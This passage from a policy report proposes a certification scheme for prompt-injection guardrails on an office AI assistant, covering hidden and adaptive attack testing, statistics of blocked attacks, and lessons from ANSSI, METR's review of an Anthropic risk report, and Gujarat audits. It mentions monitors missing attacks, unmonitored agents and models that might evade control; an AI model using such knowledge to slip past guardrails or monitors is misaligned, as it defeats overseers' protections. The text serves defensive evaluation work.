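Outside review can also lead a company to correct its claims. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks from automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report in response. It published its original review and an updated one.

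Anthropic agreed to these reviews and set some of their terms. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that oversees Anthropic could have requested an external review of the August report but had not. A request from the trust would have given management less control over who reviewed the report and what they examined.

### Whether there is anything to audit yet

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety, because developers do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on a safety benchmark may only show that the model learned to do well on the benchmark. Cotra wants developers to publish more of their evidence so that outsiders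 can judge it and develop proper standards.

This would have drawbacks. Anthropic's reason for its redactions is plausible, and examples of what a monitor missed could help an attacker get past it. But if the evidence stays secret, other researchers can't check whether the auditor interpreted it well, and METR itself found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

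Cotra's objection is strongest against broad claims, such as that a model will never try to deceive its developer. Auditors can already check narrower claims about guardrails. For example, according to thezvi's summary, the August report covers an incident in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. An auditor with access to Anthropic's systems could check a list of all running agents against the monitor's records. A reviewer with only the report could learn of such cases only if Anthropic had found and reported them.

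## How a guardrail test scheme could avoid these failures

Auditors cannot yet confirm that an AI model is safe, but a laboratory can check a narrow claim about a guardrail. A scheme for certifying the office assistant's guardrail could start from one such claim. The table shows how the scheme might address the four failures that recur under Common Criteria and FIPS 140.

| Failure | Remedy | Remaining weakness |
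|---|---|---|
| Checkbox compliance | Define the claim by the harm to prevent, and have testers try to cause it | Other harms go untested |
| Building to the test | Use hidden attacks that change every quarter, and testers who adapt | A new kind of attack may still succeed |
| Vendor-run evaluation | Let the scheme assign and pay the laboratory, and publish every result | An honest laboratory may lack skill |
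| Certification lag | Retest when the model, the tools or the known attacks change | Old results apply until the retest ends |

No existing scheme seems to combine all these measures, but European governments have tried fixed testing budgets, and an Indian state has tried assigned auditors.

### A claim that a laboratory can test

A laboratory could never confirm a claim that a guardrail "secures" the office assistant. The vendor could instead claim that the guardrail prevents the assistant from sending payroll data to anyone outside the company, whatever the assistant reads, and that it blocks at most 1% of the files employees are allowed to send. The first claim covers every route out of the company, including shared folders, so the vendor can't pass by guarding email alone. The 1% limit also prevents it from passing by blocking everything.

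Vendors can also use narrow claims to mislead. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI runs a certification scheme that refuses products with misleading claims. Its rules, *Certification de sécurité de premier niveau des produits des technologies de l'information* (ANSSI, 2023), give examples such as a firewall whose only evaluated security function is the administrator's login, and "secure network storage" whose claims leave out the secure storage. A guardrail scheme could likewise reject an office assistant submitted with its file tool switched off.

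This requires a certification body that knows the products well enough to recognise a misleading claim. ANSSI may refuse a product on these grounds as late as the end of the evaluation. A narrow claim also does not cover other harms, so a company worried about forged invoices would need a second claim and a second test.

ANSSI's laboratories also check that a product does not weaken the system it runs on. Guardrails need this check too, because a classifier that reads all of a company's email is an attractive target for attackers.

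### A configuration record that software can check

The certificate would come with a file listing the model, its instructions, the tools and permissions, and the guardrail's version and settings. Whenever the assistant started, ordinary software would compare this file with what was running. If someone had connected a new calendar tool, the administrator would find out that day instead of at the next audit.

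Patel suggests a machine-readable record of this kind for Common Criteria. Cryptographic modules have for years had indicators that show whether they are in their approved mode, and some vendors already supply tools that check a product against its certified configuration. Patel is unsure whether buyers would read a more detailed certificate, but a program would read this one for them.

The check is reliable for files the company holds, because software can compute a fingerprint that changes whenever a file does. It is weaker for a model on a provider's servers, because the company has to trust the provider's version label, which might stay the same when the model changes. Sending the model the same test prompts every night could reveal a large change, but a small one would be hard to distinguish from the model's normal variation.

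The scheme also needs a rule for when the assistant no longer matches the record. A reasonable compromise would be to suspend the certified status for a new tool or a wider permission, but only rerun the automatic tests for an edited instruction. Administrators would soon disable a check that shut the assistant down every time someone corrected a typo in its instructions, and they might ignore one that only showed a warning.

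### Public tests and a hidden set

Public tests work well when a vendor can pass them only by fixing the fault, such as a document type that the guardrail never examines or a payroll folder that the assistant can open. The vendor could run the same tests after every change.

The attacks used to test the classifier need to be hidden from the vendor, since a vendor can train on any attack it has seen. The laboratory could write 600 attacks, divide them at random into two sets of 300, and use one set in one quarter and the other in the next. Only the score on attacks that had not been used in an earlier test would count.

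If the laboratory ran the old set again next quarter, it would see how much the vendor had tuned its product to those attacks. Suppose the guardrail blocks 90% of the first set this quarter, and next quarter blocks 99% of the first set and 91% of the second. The laboratory divided the attacks at random, so the second set is unlikely to be much harder. The vendor has probably trained on the attacks it saw, and its product has hardly improved against others.

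This comparison would not reveal a leak of both sets. A few dozen extra attacks, written just before the test by someone outside the laboratory, would help detect one. If the guardrail did much worse on those attacks, the scheme would have reason to investigate, although the new author might have written harder attacks.

If a guardrail runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor receives every hidden attack during the test. Even an honest vendor may log the attacks and later train on them. The laboratory would have to run a copy of the guardrail on its own machines or treat each attack as public after one use. Writing 300 new attacks every quarter would be a substantial part of the scheme's cost.

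Vendors may also object that they cannot dispute a test they cannot see. If 12 attacks succeed, the scheme could show the vendor those 12 with the logs, as AMTSO's draft envisages for disputes, and let a reviewer from another laboratory decide whether the attacks were fair. The laboratory would then have to replace the disclosed attacks, and the scheme could not issue the certificate until the reviewer had decided.

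### What 300 blocked attacks prove

If the guardrail blocks all 300 hidden attacks, the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate is about 1%. This assumes that each attack independently has the same probability p of succeeding, so the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 1%, and smaller when p is higher.

An attack success rate of 1% is not very reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table shows how this changes with the size of the test.

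| Attacks tested, all blocked | 95% upper limit on success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

To get the last figure down to 5%, the laboratory would need about 5,800 attacks without a single success.

A pass mark of zero successful attacks would also fail many good guardrails. A guardrail that lets through 0.1% of attacks on average would have a 26% chance of letting through at least one of the 300. Allowing a few successful attacks would let more of these guardrails pass, but the test would then support a weaker claim.

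Retakes make it easier for a flawed guardrail to pass by chance. On a test of 300 attacks, a guardrail that lets through 0.5% of attacks has a 22% chance of a perfect score. If the vendor can take the test five times, the chance of at least one perfect score rises to 72%. The scheme would therefore have to limit retakes or publish the result of every attempt.

A low false positive rate can also mean many false alarms. If employees make 10,000 legitimate requests to the assistant and the guardrail wrongly blocks 1%, that is 100 false alarms. If it also stops nine of ten real attacks in that time, only nine of its 109 alarms are genuine, and employees may start to approve everything it flags.

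### Why the 1% limit may be too optimistic

The calculation assumes that the attacks are independent, which they seldom are. The 300 attacks might consist of ten ideas, each in 30 wordings. If the guardrail blocks either every wording of an idea or none, the laboratory has in effect run only ten tests, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 26%.

Most tests probably fall between these extremes. A perfect score can't show where, because it would be the same whether or not the attacks failed for related reasons. The report should therefore give the number of distinct attack ideas and how many people came up with them.

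A real attacker's attempts are related too. A classifier usually gives the same verdict on the same email, so sending it 100 times achieves little more than sending it once. This is probably one reason repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded less often than independent attempts would have. But an attacker who learns from each failure may have a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first.

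The limit also applies only to the kind of attack in the sample. If all 300 attacks were emails, the result doesn't show how the guardrail handles instructions in a screenshot or a shared document. Even for emails, the sample includes only the attacks that the laboratory's staff thought of that quarter.

### A fixed budget for adaptive attacks

Testers who revise their attacks after each failure are not taking a random sample, so the 1% limit doesn't apply to their results. The scheme can instead report how much effort they spent and whether they succeeded. French laboratories have worked to a fixed budget since 2008, when ANSSI's CSPN scheme began as an experiment.

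Under ANSSI's rules, an evaluation normally takes 25 person-days spread over at most eight weeks, plus ten person-days if the product depends on cryptography. The budget can range from 15 to 60 person-days, depending on how much work the product needs. *Strengthening Cybersecurity with Fixed Time Cybersecurity Certification of IT-Products* (ANSSI and BSI, 2022) explains that testers concentrate on the features that are most critical, exposed or prone to errors, and keep revising their plan as they learn more.

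During the evaluation, the vendor can't update the product, can talk to the laboratory only if the laboratory asks, and sees no results until ANSSI has approved them. This keeps the vendor from steering the testers, but a small mistake that the vendor could have fixed in an hour may cause the whole evaluation to fail.

The scheme does turn products away. According to slides in ANSSI's *Retours d'expérience*, the scheme issued 151 certificates from 2016 to 2021 and closed another 126 projects (45% of the total) without one. The slides do not show how many of these products failed and how many vendors withdrew for other reasons. There seems to be no study of whether the certified products had fewer vulnerabilities afterwards.

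The fixed budget covers only the laboratory's work, so waiting times could still grow. The average time between the laboratory's first report and the certificate rose from about one month in late 2016 to more than four in late 2017. ANSSI blamed the increase on repeated reports and a growing number of projects with no additional staff. A guardrail scheme would need enough reviewers as well as testers, or it could develop a queue like the one for FIPS 140-3.

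Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, started a similar scheme in 2021. Its *Current certificates according to fixed-time cybersecurity certification (BSZ)* page had reached certificate number 15 by February 2025, which suggests few vendors had used the scheme. Germany and France agreed in 2022 to recognise each other's certificates, with exceptions. According to *Exemptions from Recognition* (ANSSI and BSI, 2024), Germany does not recognise certificates issued under France's special methods for cloud software and mobile apps. A vendor with a cloud-based guardrail might therefore need separate evaluations for France and Germany.

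EN 17640, a common European evaluation method, came out in October 2022. CEN-CENELEC's *New EN 17640 helps evaluate the cybersecurity of ICT products* (2022) describes it as compatible with the French, German, Spanish and Dutch schemes. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* summarises a draft amendment that adds material on composition. This material could help with evaluating agents, which combine a model, tools and a guardrail, often from different companies.

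### Testing with the classifier defeated

The French scheme would probably not evaluate how well an email classifier detects attacks. ANSSI excludes detection functions, such as intrusion detection and file filtering, because it has no established knowledge for judging them. Its laboratories check only whether such a function gives attackers a way into the product. A vendor can pay a laboratory to develop a new test method and ask ANSSI to approve it.

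Europe's experience is therefore better evidence for testing rules and permissions on a fixed budget than for testing classifiers. But classifier testing could still use ANSSI's advice for products with complicated detection engines, which is to assume that an attacker has already taken over the engine and test whether the rest of the product still protects the sensitive data.

For the office assistant, testers could replace the classifier with a program that approves everything, then try to get the payroll file past the permissions and the rules on outgoing files. If they failed, the company would have some evidence that its payroll data was safe even when the classifier missed an attack. If they succeeded, the claim would depend on the classifier, so testers would have to attack that too.

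The scheme might allow five person-days for setting up and running the public tests, 15 for adaptive attacks and five for the report. It would also have to specify the AI tools and the number of automated attempts, since a tester directing dozens of AI agents can try far more in a day than one working alone. The report might record that the file leaked on the fourth day, or that nobody extracted it in 15 days.

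The fixed budget meets the objection that deep testing is too slow, but it means giving up on attacks that take longer to develop. EUCLEAK took two years, so a laboratory would need luck to find an attack like it in 15 days. A vendor whose customers face patient attackers could pay for a larger budget, and the certificate would state its size.

### Assigning and paying the laboratory

French vendors still choose and pay their own laboratories. Some of the best evidence on changing this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories also used to hire their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with 473 factories in 2009 and 2010.

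The researchers randomly chose 233 factories for a new system and left the other 240 as they were. Under the new system, they assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' measurements without telling them in advance which ones. In the second year, auditors also received bonuses for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, when the true figure was 59%. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more accurate under the new one. The factories then reduced their pollution, and the state government adopted the reforms in 2015.

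The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the assignment, the fixed fee, the repeated measurements or the bonuses made the difference. The new fee was also almost twice the old average, 45,000 rupees compared with 24,000. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a full audit cost about 40,000, which suggests many auditors under the old system had skipped some of the tests.

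A guardrail scheme could copy this fairly closely. Vendors would pay a standard fee into a pool, the scheme would assign a laboratory, and a second laboratory would attack one in five products again. But a second laboratory cannot repeat an adaptive attack as exactly as a second engineer can repeat an air sample. If it finds a hole that the first laboratory missed, the first may have been careless or just unlucky, so the scheme would have to judge laboratories on many tests.

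A laboratory picked at random may also lack the right skills. ANSSI licenses each of its laboratories for particular technical fields and lets several work together on a product. A guardrail scheme could test laboratories by giving each one a guardrail with ten deliberate weaknesses. It would then assign work only to those that found at least eight. This would exclude weak laboratories, although skill at finding planted weaknesses may not carry over to real ones. If only two laboratories qualified, random assignment would hardly limit the vendor's choice, and both might have long queues.

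Vendors might also look for a lenient certification body. In slides from about 2021, ANSSI warned that Europe's new scheme would have less demanding checks between national authorities, which could encourage "certificate shopping". Assigning laboratories to vendors would not prevent this if a vendor could take its guardrail to a competing scheme.

### Publishing the results

In France, the vendor decides whether to publish the certification report. To check whether an unpublished certificate is still valid, a buyer has to email the vendor and copy ANSSI. A guardrail scheme could instead publish every result, including failures, along with the configuration, the attack budget, the number of distinct attack ideas and the false positive rate.

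Publishing every test result, including failures, would stop vendors from retaking the test until they passed by luck and hiding the failures. It would also let outsiders compare the laboratories. But vendors with weak products would probably avoid the scheme unless large customers insisted on it. The laboratory would have to withhold the wording of successful attacks until the vendor had fixed them, and some fixes, such as retraining a classifier, may never fully work.

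Buyers could also follow the test as it happens. The French rules let the vendor propose an observer, usually a customer that requires the certificate. The observer learns when the evaluation starts and what the evaluators find. A company about to connect an assistant to its payroll system could reasonably ask for that role.

### Retests after a change

Some changes make old test results far less reliable than others do, so a fixed schedule alone is a poor guide to when a guardrail needs retesting. The scheme could match the size of the retest to the change.

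- If the company edits the assistant's instructions, the public tests run automatically.
- If it adds a tool or widens a permission, testers also spend three days attacking the new route.
- If the vendor retrains the classifier, the laboratory runs 300 unused attacks and spends five days on adaptive ones.
- If the company changes the model, the laboratory uses the full budget of 25 person-days.
- If someone publishes a new kind of attack, the laboratory tries it on every certified guardrail within two weeks.

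The full test would have to be much quicker than in France. If the company changed models every 13 weeks and each test took eight, the assistant would have up-to-date results for only five weeks out of 13. Five testers working in parallel could finish in one week with the same number of person-days, but the laboratory would need five skilled people free at the right time. The company could instead keep using the old model until the new one had passed, but it would have to wait for the new model's improvements.

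For products that change constantly, Patel also raises the possibility of certifying the process that produces new versions and testing only a sample of them. This would be cheaper, but a company might be using a version that nobody had tested.

When someone discovers a vulnerability in a certified product, ANSSI can suspend the certificate. The vendor has a month to propose a solution and up to three months to carry it out, and ANSSI then takes up to a month to decide whether to restore the certificate. This process can take five months, which is too long for an office assistant that will have changed models at least once by then. A guardrail scheme could still copy the immediate suspension, so that buyers know about the problem while the vendor works on a fix.

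The scheme could also remove only the affected part from the certificate. ANSSI was planning such a procedure for Common Criteria in 2021. If an attack worked only through calendar invitations, the certificate could exclude calendars and remain valid for everything else. But a vendor could use this procedure to exclude a difficult problem instead of fixing it, as when it rewrites a security target to leave out a flaw. The configuration check should therefore show the assistant as certified only if its calendar tool is switched off.

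Frequent retests favour large vendors. Suppose a vendor needs four full tests a year, which cost €100,000 in total. That is 20% of revenue for a vendor with €500,000 in sales, but only 0.2% for one with €50 million. The scheme could set fees in proportion to sales, but the largest vendors would then subsidise their competitors and might prefer a cheaper private certificate.

More frequent checks may achieve little unless they have consequences. In Gujarat, the researchers also arranged for government teams to inspect some factories about four times a year instead of twice. In early results from *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the inspectors reported more violations, but the factories did not significantly reduce their pollution. The researchers attributed this to any penalty still being several steps away.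 A failed guardrail retest should therefore lead, on the same day, to a public change to the certificate and an alert to every administrator whose assistant relies on it.
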